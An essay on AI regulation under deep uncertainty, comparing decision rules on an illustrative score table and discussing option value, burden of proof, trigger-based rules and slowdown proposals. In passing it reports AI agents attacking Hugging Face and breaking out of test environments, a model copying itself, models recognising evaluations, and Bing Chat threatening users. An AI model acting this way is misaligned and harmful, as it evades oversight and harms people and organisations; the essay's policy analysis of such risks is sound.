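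This history may understate the harm caution does, since nobody can list the inventions people gave up on because of it. Most of the precautions Steel examined were also mild, so the fact that they did little harm is weak evidence about how harmful a ban on frontier AI would be.

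## Choosing a policy when probabilities are unknown

Officials who accept that some precaution is reasonable still have to choose between testing, licensing and a pause. Decision theory, the study of how to choose under uncertainty, offers several rules, some of which need no probabilities. The rules can lead to different policies, and an invented example helps explain why.

### Four policies in four worlds

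Suppose officials believe that one of four things is true, but don't know which:

- **World A:** AI is safe.
- **World B:** AI is dangerous, but tests catch the dangerous models.
- **World C:** AI is dangerous, tests miss it, and only delay helps.
- **World D:** A less careful rival takes the lead, which does the most harm if developers at home have slowed down.

The table gives a score for each policy in each world. The scores are illustrative and do not come from any data. A score of 100 means people get the full benefit of safe AI without delay, and −1000 means a catastrophe.

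| | A: safe | B: tests work | C: only delay helps | D: rival leads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No new rule | 100 | −1000 | −1000 | 40 |
| Testing and disclosure | 98 | 60 | −1000 | 50 |
| Licensing | 85 | 80 | −600 | −200 |
| Pause | 40 | 40 | 20 | −1000 |

Testing prevents the catastrophe in world B and sacrifices little if AI is safe, but it achieves nothing in world C. Licensing slows developers enough to make the disaster in world C less severe, but in world D the slowdown lets the rival gain on them.

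If one policy did at least as well as another in every world and better in at least one, officials could discard the worse policy. Dominitz and Manski (2025) write in *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* that almost all researchers accept this step, and that the hard part is choosing among the options that remain. Here officials can't discard anything, because each of the four policies is the best one in some world.

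### Three rules

**Expected value** is the rule behind cost-benefit analysis. Officials multiply a policy's score in each world by that world's probability and add up the results. If the probabilities are 90, 4, 3 and 3 percent, testing gets 0.90 × 98 + 0.04 × 60 − 0.03 × 1000 + 0.03 × 50 = 62.1, and licensing comes second with 55.7. But a small change can reverse the order. If world C had a 5 percent chance and world A 88 percent, licensing would come first, with 42.0 to testing's 40.1.

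**Maximin**, the rule that Gardiner borrowed from Rawls, compares policies only by their worst possible scores. The worst score for licensing is −600, while every other policy could score −1000, so maximin selects licensing.

**Minimax regret** comes from the statistician Leonard Savage, who in 1951 criticised maximin as too pessimistic. A policy's regret in a given world is the gap between its score and the best score available there, and the rule selects the policy whose largest regret is smallest. Licensing has its largest regret, 620, in world C, where the pause has the best score, 20. Every other policy has a largest regret of at least 1,000, so this rule again selects licensing.

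| | Expected value | Worst score | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| No new rule | 21.2 | −1000 | 1080 |
| Testing and disclosure | **62.1** | −1000 | 1020 |
| Licensing | 55.7 | **−600** | **620** |
| Pause | 8.2 | −1000 | 1050 |

Maximin and minimax regret agree here but often disagree. Manski (2026), in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined*, compares two medical treatments whose success rates are known only within limits. Suppose an old drug cures between 40 and 60 percent of patients and a new one between 20 and 90 percent. Maximin selects the old drug because its worst-case cure rate is higher. Minimax regret selects the new one because the old drug's cure rate could be as much as 50 points below the new drug's, while the new drug's could be at most 40 points below the old drug's.

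If the doctor can divide the patients between the drugs, the minimax-regret choice is to give the new one to about 56 percent of them, which reduces the largest possible shortfall to 22 points. Governments can't easily hedge like this against an AI catastrophe, because pausing half the companies would leave everyone exposed to a catastrophe caused by the other half.

Climate researchers have used minimax regret on real policy questions. *Robustness to Model Uncertainties Drives More Rapid CO2 Emissions Reductions* (2026) looks for the emissions policy with the smallest maximum regret across 100 versions of a model. A review of such work, *Modeling Uncertainty in Integrated Assessment Models* (2025), describes maximin as often too conservative and minimax regret as less so. Climate researchers can calculate how each policy would perform in each version of their model, but anyone comparing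 AI policies has to guess how each would perform, as well as the probabilities.

### Regulating without numbers

Tokson thinks governments can act without precise probabilities, and he argues that maximin suits AI. He considers a regulation that reduces a meaningful risk of catastrophe better than waiting until its gains and losses are easier to measure. He called SB 1047, a 2024 California bill that would have imposed basic safety requirements on frontier developers, a small step in the right direction.

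The conclusion is reasonable, but it doesn't follow from maximin. In the table, testing has the same worst score as no new rule, so maximin gives officials no reason to prefer it, even though it prevents the catastrophe in world B. Minimax regret favours testing, but only narrowly, with a maximum regret of 1020 against 1080 for no new rule. Most people who support basic safety requirements think they make a catastrophe less likely, which is a claim about probabilities, if a rough one. Tokson also accepts that a rule would be unjustified if its uncertain harm to innovation probably outweighed its uncertain protection, and officials can't judge that from the worst case alone.

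Maximin also ignores what officials do know about probabilities. Phillips-Robins (2022), in *Catastrophic Risk, Uncertainty, and Agency Analysis*, imagines a heart drug that will probably save thousands of lives. Experts see a 0.001 percent chance that the trials missed a serious problem, in which case the drug would harm millions of people. Maximin requires the regulator to reject the drug. Likewise, if the chance of world C fell to one in a million, maximin would still select licensing, even though testing scores 13 points more in world A, by far the most likely world.

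Supporters of maximin can reply, as Gardiner would, that policymakers should consider only realistic threats. Phillips-Robins answers that officials need probabilities to decide which threats are realistic, and that once they have them they might as well do a cost-benefit analysis. He calls deep uncertainty incoherent in practical policymaking because every choice implies a probability.

But a choice can imply only a wide range of probabilities. Suppose worlds B and D keep their chances of 4 and 3 percent. Someone who chooses testing over licensing because of its expected value must think that world C has less than about a 4.5 percent chance. They might think the chance is 4 percent or 0.01 percent, or just "fairly unlikely". As with the break-even test, officials only need to know which side of the threshold the probability is on. If experts disagree about that too, expected value won't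 settle the choice.

Phillips-Robins accepts that expected value also has problems. For some kinds of event, extreme cases are much more common than they would be on a bell curve. Between 1871 and 2021, the largest monthly rise in the S&P 500, an index of American shares, was 50.3 percent. If monthly changes had followed a bell curve with the same average and spread, it would have been around 16 percent. Similarly, the few worst pandemics and wars do most of the harm, so their average harm depends heavily on disasters that may not have happened yet. He therefore wants agencies to start with the numbers but also make a plausible case in words.

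### Using a range of probabilities

Officials who cannot settle on a single set of probabilities can use a range of them, as the law professor Daniel Farber recommended to American agencies in *Catastrophic Uncertainty and Regulatory Impact Analysis* (2022). White House guidance at the time told agencies to describe several scenarios when they could not estimate probabilities, but not how to construct or use them. Farber calls maximin, the rule of choosing the policy with the least bad worst case, "a blunt tool", particularly when precaution is very expensive. He notes that even Sunstein has come to endorse it for some catastrophic risks, with safeguards.

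Farber sees more promise in a rule called α-maxmin. Officials calculate a policy's expected value twice, once with the most pessimistic probabilities they find credible and once with the most optimistic. They then combine the two:

α × pessimistic value + (1 − α) × optimistic value

The weight α is a number from 0 to 1, and a more cautious official chooses a higher one. In Farber's example, one model predicts an expected harm of $1 billion and another $10 billion, and nobody knows which is right. Leaving aside any extra dislike of large losses, an official with an α of 0.7 would treat the harm as $7.3 billion, and one with an α of 0.3 as $3.7 billion.

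This rule gives weight to what people could gain as well as what they could lose, which matters for a technology that might cure diseases. It also relies on judgments that a politician can make without training in statistics, about which best and worst cases are worth considering and how pessimistic to be. But the theory doesn't specify a value for α. In Farber's example, two sensible officials could differ by a factor of two about the harm even if they agreed on all the evidence.

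Some economists consider it irrational to treat unknown odds differently from known ones. In a classic experiment, people can bet on the colour of a ball drawn from an urn that is half red and half blue, or from one with an unknown mix of the two. Most prefer the urn with the known mix whichever colour they have to bet on. This looks inconsistent, because if less than half the balls in the other urn are red, more than half must be blue.

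Farber replies that outside the laboratory, the unknown urn may also contain green balls. When two models of a situation disagree completely, we probably don't understand the situation, and the truth may be something neither model allows for. That is a good reason for some extra caution about AI, though the same reasoning applies to the effects of regulating it.

Farber does not claim that one method is right for every case. Another method he describes gives each possible set of probabilities a weight, but he thinks it works best when officials already know all the possible models, which they rarely do with a new danger. He advises agencies to explain which methods they used and why, and to share standard scenarios where they can, so that people can compare rules.

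### Who writes the list?

All these methods start from a list of possible worlds, and the choice of worlds can matter more than the choice of rule. If officials remove world D from the table because they doubt that any rival could take the lead, the pause has a worst score of 20 and a largest regret of 60, so maximin and minimax regret both select it. If they keep world D but remove world C, both rules select testing. Officials who call the danger a hoax might believe that only world A is possible, in which case having no new rule is best. Officials who all use maximin can choose any of the four policies, depending on which worlds they take seriously.

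Expected value depends less on which worlds are listed, because an unlikely world has little weight, but the list can still affect the result. If world D is removed and the other probabilities are scaled up to total 100 percent, licensing beats testing by 63.6 to 62.5.

In this example, the choice between maximin and minimax regret matters less than whether officials think a slowdown would let a rival take the lead. They would have to judge that from evidence, not from a decision rule.

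It also means that someone can get the result they want by editing the list of worlds. Suppose an opponent of licensing adds world E, in which AI is safe but a government uses its control over licences to seize power. Licensing scores −1000 there, and the other policies score the same as in world A. Every policy now has a worst score of −1000, so maximin no longer favours licensing, and minimax regret switches to testing. The opponent has not made up evidence or changed any existing score, and world E is not absurd.

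Dominitz and Manski describe two mistakes people make when listing what might happen. Some are sure of one possibility without good grounds, so their list is too short. Others ignore credible information and include possibilities they should rule out. Dominitz and Manski admit that "credible" is hard to define. Even a careful list leaves out dangers nobody has thought of, so it contains only what Manski calls "known unknowns".

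### Robust decision making

Lempert, Popper and Bankes (2003), in *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years*, consider any small set of scenarios "ultimately arbitrary", a criticism that applies to the four worlds above. At RAND, they developed a method called robust decision making, which uses computers to examine hundreds to millions of scenarios:

1. Analysts list the policies, the uncertain factors and the different standards by which people would judge the results.
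2. They build a computer model of how these are connected, and run each policy under many combinations of assumptions.
3. They look for the conditions in which each policy fails.
4. They change the policies to deal with those failures, and test them again.

The aim is to find a policy that does reasonably well in most scenarios compared with the alternatives, even if it is the best in none of them. *Tough enough?* (Mogensen and Thorstad, 2022) describes an early use of the method, in which David Robalino and Robert Lempert compared a carbon tax, subsidies for clean technology and a combination of the two. They selected 1,611 sets of assumptions to represent a much larger number, and identified the five factors that mattered most. The combination could do better than the tax alone if people differed in their preferences and the new technology either became much cheaper with scale or spread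 as people learned from using it. Policymakers could therefore see what they would have to believe to prefer each policy.

This approach favours testing in the invented table, because testing comes within 20 points of the best score in worlds A, B and D. Licensing comes close only in A and B. Analysts would then try to improve testing in world C, where it fails, and might add a slowdown that begins automatically if researchers find that models can deceive the tests. Lempert and colleagues expect robust policies to be adaptive in this way. In their main example, on economic growth and the environment, no fixed strategy was robust.

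Mogensen and Thorstad raise the objection that this method may rely on hidden probabilities, because counting the scenarios in which a policy does well amounts to treating them all as equally likely. If an analyst divided world A into ten slightly different versions, the share of worlds in which having no new rule comes within 20 points of the best score would rise from two in four to eleven in thirteen. Maximin and minimax regret don't have this weakness, because repeating a world changes neither the worst score nor the largest regret. Mogensen and Thorstad think supporters of the method may be able to answer the objection. They also suggest an analogy with approval voting, in which people vote for every candidate they find acceptable. Each scenario is like a voter, and the robust policy is the one acceptable to the most voters.

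Letting people who disagree add their own scenarios protects against a rigged list better than more computing power does. A computer only varies the factors that somebody put into the model, and there is no accepted model for AI. Lempert (2025), in *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty and the Great Acceleration*, wants policy experts, decision-makers and the public to develop solutions together. Opponents will find a policy harder to dismiss if it does tolerably well on a list of scenarios they helped to write.

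### A speed limit that changes with the evidence

Regulators also don't know what AI companies know. *Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) models a company deciding how far to scale up a technology that may turn out to be beneficial or harmful. The company learns about the danger both by scaling up and by waiting, and it can't undo any scaling up. It is more willing to scale up than the public would be, because it gets more of the gains or suffers less of the harm. The regulator can use taxes, subsidies or limits, but doesn't know what the company will learn.

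Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that an adaptive speed limit gives the best worst-case guarantee, meaning that no other policy would leave the public better off if the company's knowledge and motives turned out to be as unhelpful as possible. The regulator works out how fast it would scale up the technology itself, given what it knows so far, and forbids the company to go any faster. It adjusts the limit as it learns more.

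The proof has two parts. In the first, the company knows nothing that the regulator doesn't. The regulator then can't do better than by choosing its own preferred speed, so no policy can guarantee a better result. In the second, the company knows more and chooses to stay below the limit. Since the company is keener on speed than the public is, anything that makes it hold back would also make the public want to hold back, so its extra knowledge can only help.

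A tax does not offer the same protection as a fixed limit, which stops a company however confident it is. *Robust Technology Regulation* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2024) shows that under a simple tax on development, a company may become a little more optimistic each month merely because no disaster has happened. It stays just confident enough to pay the tax and continue, and there is no bound on how badly this can turn out for the public.

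Among the policies that share the best guarantee, the speed limit is also the only one the regulator would never have a reason to replace later. This matters because a company may ignore a rule if it expects the regulator to back down.

The result is a good argument for the form of a pacing rule, but it doesn't show how strict the rule should be. The guarantee covers uncertainty about the company but not about the technology. To set the limit, the regulator still needs an initial probability that the technology is harmful, and experts can't agree on one. If the regulator starts out too optimistic, the limit will be too high.

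In June 2026, Koh and Sanguanmoo wrote that the 2023 call for a pause seemed premature because more powerful AI had not caused significant harm. They added that the time for any limit might still be some way off. The following month, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. Under an adaptive limit, the regulator could then have barred developers from scaling up further until it knew more. But Koh and Sanguanmoo's model contains only one company, so no rival can overtake it while it waits. In the invented table, leaving out the rival was enough to make a pause look like the best policy.

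## Acting now or waiting for evidence

A limit that changes with the evidence helps only if regulators learn about a danger in time to act. Early in a technology's life, governments know too little to regulate it well. Later they know more, but by then people depend on the technology, and changing it is slow and expensive. David Collingridge described this problem, now called the Collingridge dilemma, in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980).

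As the economist Joshua Gans recalls in Business and Finance, Thomas Midgley invented a lead additive that stopped car engines from knocking, and Freon, a chemical that was key to refrigeration. The additive caused lead poisoning and Freon damaged the ozone layer. Governments eventually banned both, but only after manufacturers had spent decades designing products around them.

Some decisions about AI are just as hard to undo. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, nobody can recall the copies. An insurer that replaced its claims staff with AI years ago may no longer employ anyone who could train new staff. Other decisions are easy to reverse. A company can delete a model it has trained but not released, unless somebody has stolen a copy or the model has copied itself.

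### The value of keeping a choice open

In 1974 the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher showed why it can be better to wait even when going ahead looks profitable. They were writing about wild land, which people can develop later if they leave it alone now but can't easily restore once they have built on it.

Suppose a government has to decide whether electricity companies may let AI agents run the grid for the next two years. The agents have a 60 percent chance of being safe and saving the country $10 billion a year, and a 40 percent chance of being unreliable and costing it $10 billion a year. At the end of the first year, researchers will find out whether the agents are safe, but companies that have switched to them can't switch back.

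- **Go ahead now.** The average gain is $2 billion a year, or $4 billion in total.
- **Wait a year.** The government then allows the agents only if they are safe. A 60 percent chance of gaining $10 billion is worth $6 billion.

Going ahead passes an ordinary cost-benefit test, but waiting is worth $6 billion, which is $2 billion more. An official who didn't account for the coming evidence would value waiting at only $2 billion, the average gain from the second year. The other $4 billion is option value, the worth of keeping a choice open until more is known. It comes from the 40 percent chance that the evidence will prevent a $10 billion loss. This holds even if the official doesn't dislike risk.

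If companies could switch back from the agents, the government should go ahead. It would gain $2 billion on average in the first year and $6 billion in the second, because companies would drop them if they proved unreliable.

The same arithmetic can count against a law. Suppose the odds were reversed, so that the agents had a 60 percent chance of being unreliable, and that companies could remove them but Congress could never repeal a ban. The ban would gain nothing. Allowing the agents would lose $2 billion on average in the first year but keep a 40 percent chance of gaining $10 billion in the second, so it would be worth $2 billion overall. The government should then hold off on the ban, even though the agents are probably harmful. If Congress could lift the ban after a year, banning the agents first would be worth more, at $4 billion.

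Congress can repeal any law, but it rarely does so quickly, and repeal doesn't bring back a company that a bad law has put out of business. Human extinction would be more permanent than either of these harms, which favours caution about the worst dangers, provided that the precaution is easy to lift.

### Does waiting bring evidence?

In the example, the researchers find out the truth after a year whatever the government does. Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, make a similar assumption about the whole economy. In their model, a new technology grows faster than the old one and any industry can adopt it, but it may turn out to have very harmful uses. If that disaster happens, some of the industries that adopted it can't go back. An industry should adopt when

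gain this year > chance of a disaster this year × chance of getting stuck × loss from being stuck

In one numerical example, there is a 20 percent chance that the technology is dangerous and, if it is, a 5 percent chance of disaster each year. The chance of a disaster in the first year is then 1 percent. The estimated chance that the technology is dangerous falls to about 8 percent after 20 years without a disaster, and to about 3 percent after 40. Industries with little potential for harm should adopt the technology early, and the others later.

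The best pace of adoption turns out to be very slow. If the new technology improves by 2.6 percent a year, compared with 2 percent for the old one, full adoption takes about 40 years. If it improves by 3.8 percent a year, full adoption takes almost 60. A better technology should spread more slowly because it does more damage when people misuse it. And when growth is fast, most of the benefits lie far in the future, so a short delay gives up only a small share of them.

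Those decades depend on severe assumptions. The model assumes that a disaster costs each industry using the technology between one and five times what the industry produces with it, and that half of those industries cannot stop using it. When the damage is smaller than the gain, Acemoglu and Lensman find that a faster-growing technology should instead spread faster. Their model also concerns how quickly industries adopt AI, not how quickly developers build new AI systems. It supports one of the policies they recommend, which is keeping AI out of the most dangerous uses until the risk looks low.

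A harder problem is that a year without a disaster may be only weak evidence that the next year will be safe. Acemoglu and Lensman treat the danger as a fixed property of the technology that people gradually discover, but next year's frontier models will have abilities that this year's lack.

Gans doubts that time alone brings evidence. In *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (2024), he distinguishes lab learning, where researchers can discover a harm before anyone uses the technology, from learning by doing, where the harm shows up only in use. If people learn by doing, a government that waits is just as ignorant a year later. With the original odds for the electricity grid, the results are as follows:

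| | Companies can switch back | Companies can't switch back |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers learn the truth anyway | Go ahead: $8 billion. Wait: $6 billion | Go ahead: $4 billion. Wait: $6 billion |
| People learn only through use | Go ahead: $8 billion. Wait: $2 billion | Go ahead: $4 billion. Wait: $2 billion |

Waiting is the better choice in only one of the four cases. When people can learn only through use and companies can switch back, Gans's reasoning supports trying the agents even if they are probably harmful. With these figures, trying them would be worthwhile as long as the chance of harm was below two in three, because companies could switch back after a bad first year.

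When companies can't switch back, the best choice is often to let only some of them use the agents at first. Gans assumes that wider use makes a harm more likely to be discovered. If half the companies use the agents, for example, there is a 50 percent chance of discovering a harm that exists. On that assumption, the government should let three-quarters of the companies use them in the first year, which is worth $4.25 billion.

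This is a good argument about job loss. Economic Policy's *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence* lists the replacement of workers, misinformation and disruption to education as harms that are hard to assess without real use. Laboratory tests could not have shown that employers would hire fewer young people for jobs exposed to AI. The argument is much weaker for catastrophe, because nobody would be left after extinction to use what was learned. Gans himself says that the recent calls for regulation he has in mind mostly concern more familiar harms. Developers can also learn something about the early steps towards a catastrophe without a wide release. The break-outs of 2026 began in test environments, although the victims were outside them.

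### A trial before release

Regulators could also require a small trial. In *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026) compare this with a tax. They previously proposed a temporary tax on robots, but here they conclude that a tax would not work well because developers and regulators disagree about the danger.

Suppose a developer would earn $500 million by releasing a model that might do $10 billion of damage. The regulator puts the chance of that damage at 10 percent, so it expects a loss of $1 billion and wants to stop the release. The developer puts the chance at 1 percent. Even if the law makes it pay for any damage, it expects to pay only $100 million, so it releases the model. The developer might also be unable to pay the full $10 billion, which would make liability a weaker deterrent.

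If the regulator charged a tax in advance, based on its own estimate of the damage, it would have to charge optimistic developers more to get them to make the right choices. But it can't see what a developer believes, so a developer could pretend to be worried to get a lower tax.

Guerreiro and colleagues propose two stages instead. If the regulator is fairly sure that a model is safe enough, it allows a full release. Otherwise it limits the release to a small group of users, studies the results, and then either approves the model or orders the developer to withdraw it. The regulator doesn't need to know what the developer believes. In their economic model, this produces the best outcome for society, which no simple tax per user can achieve. Financial regulators already run trials of this kind. Britain's began in 2015, and more than 50 others have followed. Guerreiro and colleagues also cite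 Anthropic's restricted release of Claude Mythos in April 2026 as a voluntary trial.

"Best for society" here means best according to the regulator's beliefs. If the developer is right about the danger and the regulator is too pessimistic, the regulator may keep a valuable product off the market, and this would still count as a success under this definition. A trial is also no use if the developer can't undo the release, so the regulator in the model then has to allow or forbid the release based on what it already knows. A trial with a few thousand users also wouldn't stop an agent from breaking out of the developer's own computers before release.

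### The dispute over evidence-based policy

In 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom of California vetoed SB 1047, the safety bill that Tokson defended. Newsom said the state's approach had to be based on "empirical evidence and science". Representative Zoe Lofgren and other members of Congress had told him there was little scientific evidence that advanced models would cause mass casualties. In *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy*, the computer scientist Rishi Bommasani and 16 co-authors asked for a high standard of evidence before governments adopt "highly committal" policies.

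The case for such a standard rests largely on what its supporters call marginal risk, meaning how much AI adds to a danger. If AI adds little, spending money on checking orders of dangerous biological materials might save more lives than regulating AI, and it would also help against attackers who don't use AI.

Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, reply that a high standard of proof can block the rules that would produce the proof. AI companies hold much of the evidence. When Microsoft's Bing Chat threatened some of its users in 2023, the company fixed the problem but never published a report on its cause. Lawyers commonly advise companies not to put dangers in writing, because the documents could help someone sue them. Evidence about rare disasters also tends to understate the risk. The space shuttle *Challenger* completed nine missions before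 the launch that destroyed it, and engineers took those successes as a reason to worry less.

Casper and colleagues divide rules into two kinds. Substantive rules limit what developers may do with AI, while process rules limit how they go about it. In the food industry, a ban on an ingredient is a substantive rule and a nutrition label requirement is a process rule. They accept that thin evidence can be a legitimate reason to postpone a substantive rule, but they see it as a reason to adopt process rules sooner, because governments learn more through those rules. They list 15 suitable measures, including registering frontier models, having outsiders assess the risks, reporting incidents and protecting whistleblowers. By their count, the European Union had fully adopted nine of these by February 2025 and the United States had fully adopted one.

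They also compare today's calls for more evidence with those of the tobacco and fossil fuel industries, which used scientific uncertainty to delay regulation for years. The comparison is a good reason to ask who benefits from delay, but it doesn't show that the dangers of AI are real. By the mid-1960s researchers had strong evidence that smoking killed people, and nobody has evidence like that about an AI catastrophe.

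The two camps' policies differ less than their slogans. Many supporters of evidence-based policy also want developers to test models before release and disclose more about their safety practices, and want legal protection for outside researchers who look for flaws. The camps mostly disagree about how much evidence a government needs before it restricts what developers may build or release.

Casper and colleagues may be too relaxed about process rules, though. They call the danger of some unnecessary paperwork practically negligible, which is fair for a single registration form but less so for 15 duties at once. They also argue that process rules would lead to heavier ones, as some fear, only if the information gathered persuaded legislators. That is how democracy should work, but legislators can also overreact to an alarming report. Even a thousand reports of small failures might leave experts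 as divided about extinction as they are now.

### Who has to prove what

"Burden of proof" can mean having to produce evidence, or losing the argument if the evidence is inconclusive. People who want developers to prove that AI is safe, and people who want governments to prove that it isn't, often fail to distinguish these two meanings.

Developers should produce most of the evidence, since they have the models and the test results. If a government had to show that a secret model was dangerous before asking for its test results, it could almost never ask for them.

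Who should lose when the evidence is inconclusive depends on what the rule costs. By the logic of the break-even test, a rule is worth adopting if the chance that the danger is real exceeds

cost of the rule ÷ harm the rule would prevent if the danger is real

Suppose a danger would do $10 billion of damage if it is real, and any one of three rules would prevent it. A reporting duty that costs $10 million is worth adopting if the chance that the danger is real is at least 0.1 percent. That chance must be at least 10 percent to justify a delay in release that costs $1 billion, and at least 50 percent to justify a ban that costs $5 billion. Courts similarly demand more proof to imprison a person than to make them pay damages.

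Because of option value, legislators should ask for more evidence if a rule will be hard to repeal, and for less if they will learn something from it. A reporting duty that prevents no harm directly can still be worth having if the reports might change a later decision about a $5 billion ban.

Narayanan and Kapoor would object that the state has to justify any limit on freedom. This approach also requires the government to have good evidence for bans and long delays. They could still complain that a hundred minor rules, each adopted on almost no evidence, would add up to a heavy burden. Legislators can avoid that by judging the rules together. The loss from extinction is so large that it could justify almost any rule meant to prevent it, so the most important evidence there is evidence that the rule would work.

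### Build now, restrict later

Winter and Bullock (2026), in *Radical Optionality*, turn the difference between learning and restricting into a strategy. Christoph Winter and Charlie Bullock, of the Institute for Law & AI, want governments to avoid heavy regulation for now while they quickly build up the ability to regulate well. They start from four assumptions:

1. There is a real possibility that AI will change the world at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did, and that such AI will arrive within ten years.
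2. Nobody knows what it will be able to do, what benefits and dangers it will bring, or how best to handle them.
3. A technology of such military importance will need some government oversight.
4. Governments need years to build competent institutions, so they can't wait until such AI exists.

Most of the measures Winter and Bullock recommend would cost taxpayers more than they cost developers. Companies would report sensitive information to a government office and publish the rest, and auditors would check the companies' claims. Employees could warn the government about a serious danger even if nobody had broken a law. Agencies would test models themselves, help companies protect their models from foreign spies and pay enough to hire good people. Congress would not block state laws on AI before it had decided on a federal policy. Winter and Bullock estimate that one reporting rule, which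 the Biden administration proposed and the government later abandoned, would have required about five companies to send an email every few months.

The plan is radical because it would have governments spend almost without limit on such preparations. They argue that a measure with a 95 percent chance of achieving nothing could still be worth many times its price, but that is true only if someone can explain why the measure has a 5 percent chance of working.

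They prefer to wait partly because of how past decisions about regulation turned out. They argue that strict rules made nuclear power too expensive, and that hundreds of thousands of people have probably died early from air pollution as a result. The Audio Home Recording Act of 1992 set rules for home taping just before personal computers made most of those rules obsolete. They think the American government was right, in hindsight, to take a hands-off approach to the early internet. They still accept that the market can't handle everything, since hardly anyone would let private citizens buy nuclear weapons.

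Three cases can't establish a general rule, and leaded petrol supports the opposite conclusion. The problem in the nuclear case may also have been as much that nobody relaxed the rules as that they came too early. If so, the case supports making rules easy to loosen.

The plan's main weakness is time, because an option has no value if it expires before anyone can use it. Suppose Congress needs a year after the first clear warning to pass a law, and an agency needs another year to write the detailed rules. If AI goes from worrying to dangerous in a year, the rules will arrive a year late, however good the agency's staff are. Winter and Bullock point out that Congress passed only 27 bills that became law in 2023. Emergency powers would be faster, but the two leave these out of their plan because a government could abuse them.

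They also expect that a stronger response might be politically inevitable if AI began to pose dire risks to public safety. Events since they published the essay in April 2026 are not encouraging. After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, the White House settled for a voluntary accord. The attack was far from a catastrophe, but it was a warning, and a government that is able to act may still be unwilling to.

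Bullock (2026) accepts that people confident in strict regulation will think his plan does not go far enough, but says they should still prefer it to the status quo. He is right, because an agency without skilled testers couldn't run a licensing system either. Supporters of licensing therefore need nearly everything on his list, and they disagree with him only about holding off on stricter regulation.

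### Leaving it to the courts

Others think even this is too much. Dickinson argues in *Law Proofing the Future* that existing law is enough, because people can already sue for harm, enforce contracts and have criminals prosecuted, whatever technology was involved. He describes a pattern in which people marvel at a new technology, then fear it, then legislate. For example, the Catholic Church called printing a "divine art" before it came to fear it.

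Gregory Dickinson, a law professor, gives several reasons to expect bad results from laws written for one technology. Legislators can't gather the detailed knowledge they would need. Agencies' rules go out of date because they are so laborious to change. Large companies have the most to gain from shaping a law and can best afford to obey it. When Mississippi required social media platforms to verify users' ages, for example, the small platform Bluesky stopped operating in the state. Dickinson thinks new laws should be rare, modest and general.

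General law can deal reasonably well with many of AI's ordinary harms, but it is poorly suited to catastrophe and job loss, the two fears that drive most of the debate. Courts work well when harms are common, limited and easy to trace. If an AI tool defrauds a customer, the customer can sue, and judges can work out sensible rules as similar cases arrive. Hugging Face, too, is an identifiable victim with an identifiable attacker. But a lawsuit normally comes after the harm, and no company could pay for mass death, so the threat of a lawsuit deters companies less than it should. Job loss is a different problem, because an employer who replaces staff with AI usually hasn't broken any law.

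### If-then rules

Legislators can save time by passing a rule today that takes effect only if a specified event occurs. Senator Wyden's bill does this with unemployment benefits, and Winter and Bullock suggest using such if-then rules for AI. The trigger could be a capability threshold, a level of ability at which a model would be dangerous without further safeguards. For example, if tests show that a model can guide a beginner through making a biological weapon, the developer would have to wait to release it until outside testers have tried and failed to get around its safeguards.

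People who disagree about the future can agree on a rule like this. Those who think no model will ever reach the threshold expect the rule to require nothing beyond testing, and those who expect a model to reach it next year get protection in time.

The threshold has to be low enough to leave time to respond. Suppose a model becomes dangerous when it scores 100 on some test, and the best score doubles every four months. A threshold of 25 gives eight months' warning, which is enough if developers need six months to put safeguards in place. If the score starts doubling every two months, the same threshold gives only four months' warning, and the safeguards come too late. A lower threshold would be safer but would also restrict more models that never become dangerous.

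The rule also has to specify the test and who runs it. AI test results can be unreliable, because a model may recognise that it is being tested and its developer has a reason to prefer a test that will keep the model below the threshold. Even METR could not say for certain whether Anthropic's models had crossed the company's early warning threshold. A law should therefore specify in advance what happens when the result is unclear. It could treat an unclear result as crossing the threshold if the consequence is a month of extra testing, but require a clear result if the consequence is a long ban.

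Statutory thresholds can quickly go out of date. SB 1047 would have covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. Within months of the veto, the Chinese company DeepSeek released one of the world's best models, built on a base model whose final training run apparently cost less than $6 million. Winter and Bullock would let an agency update such definitions, though they admit that officials are less accountable to voters than legislators are. A legislature could keep more control by setting the consequences itself and letting the agency revise only the tests that trigger them.

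## Slowing AI development: what delay buys and costs

Slowing AI development is worthwhile only if governments can enforce the slowdown and researchers use the extra time to make AI safer. In July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies asked the American government to start preparing for a slowdown.

Employees of frontier AI labs warned in an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", that companies believed they were close to automating AI research, and that AI might then improve faster than people could understand or control. They wanted the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for a slowdown, but did not ask anyone to slow down yet. Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* (2026), counted 1,224 signatures within a day, including those of Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. About 4 percent of the staff of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google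 had signed, so the letter is better evidence of what some senior researchers fear than of what most employees think.

The signatories appealed to the government because they thought no company could risk slowing down alone, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Nate Soares of MIRI, an AI safety organisation, found the letter too mild. He said that if experts similarly disagreed about whether a bridge would collapse, someone would close it immediately.

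The think tank IFP found mixed evidence for the letter's claims. Leaders at OpenAI and Anthropic expect to fully automate AI research by 2028, but as of August, independent tests by the research group Epoch AI showed no recent acceleration in AI progress. IFP still recommends preparing, mainly through measures that would be useful even if the danger never came.

### Four ways to slow down

The week after the letter, AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* set out four options for the United States.

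| Option | Example | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Temporary pause | All computing power goes to serving customers | Companies could prepare training data for later |
| Minimum shares of computing power | 70 percent for customers, 25 percent for safety research | Safety research can also make models more capable |
| Lag | Companies may use only models at least nine months old for AI research | Auditors must recognise which work counts as AI research |
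| Risk ceiling | Less than 1 percent existential risk per company per month | Assessors must estimate the risk |

The group would make companies publish the research they do with the minimum share of computing power set aside for safety. A company that used this computing power to improve its products would then have to reveal the improvements to its rivals, so it would have little reason to cheat.

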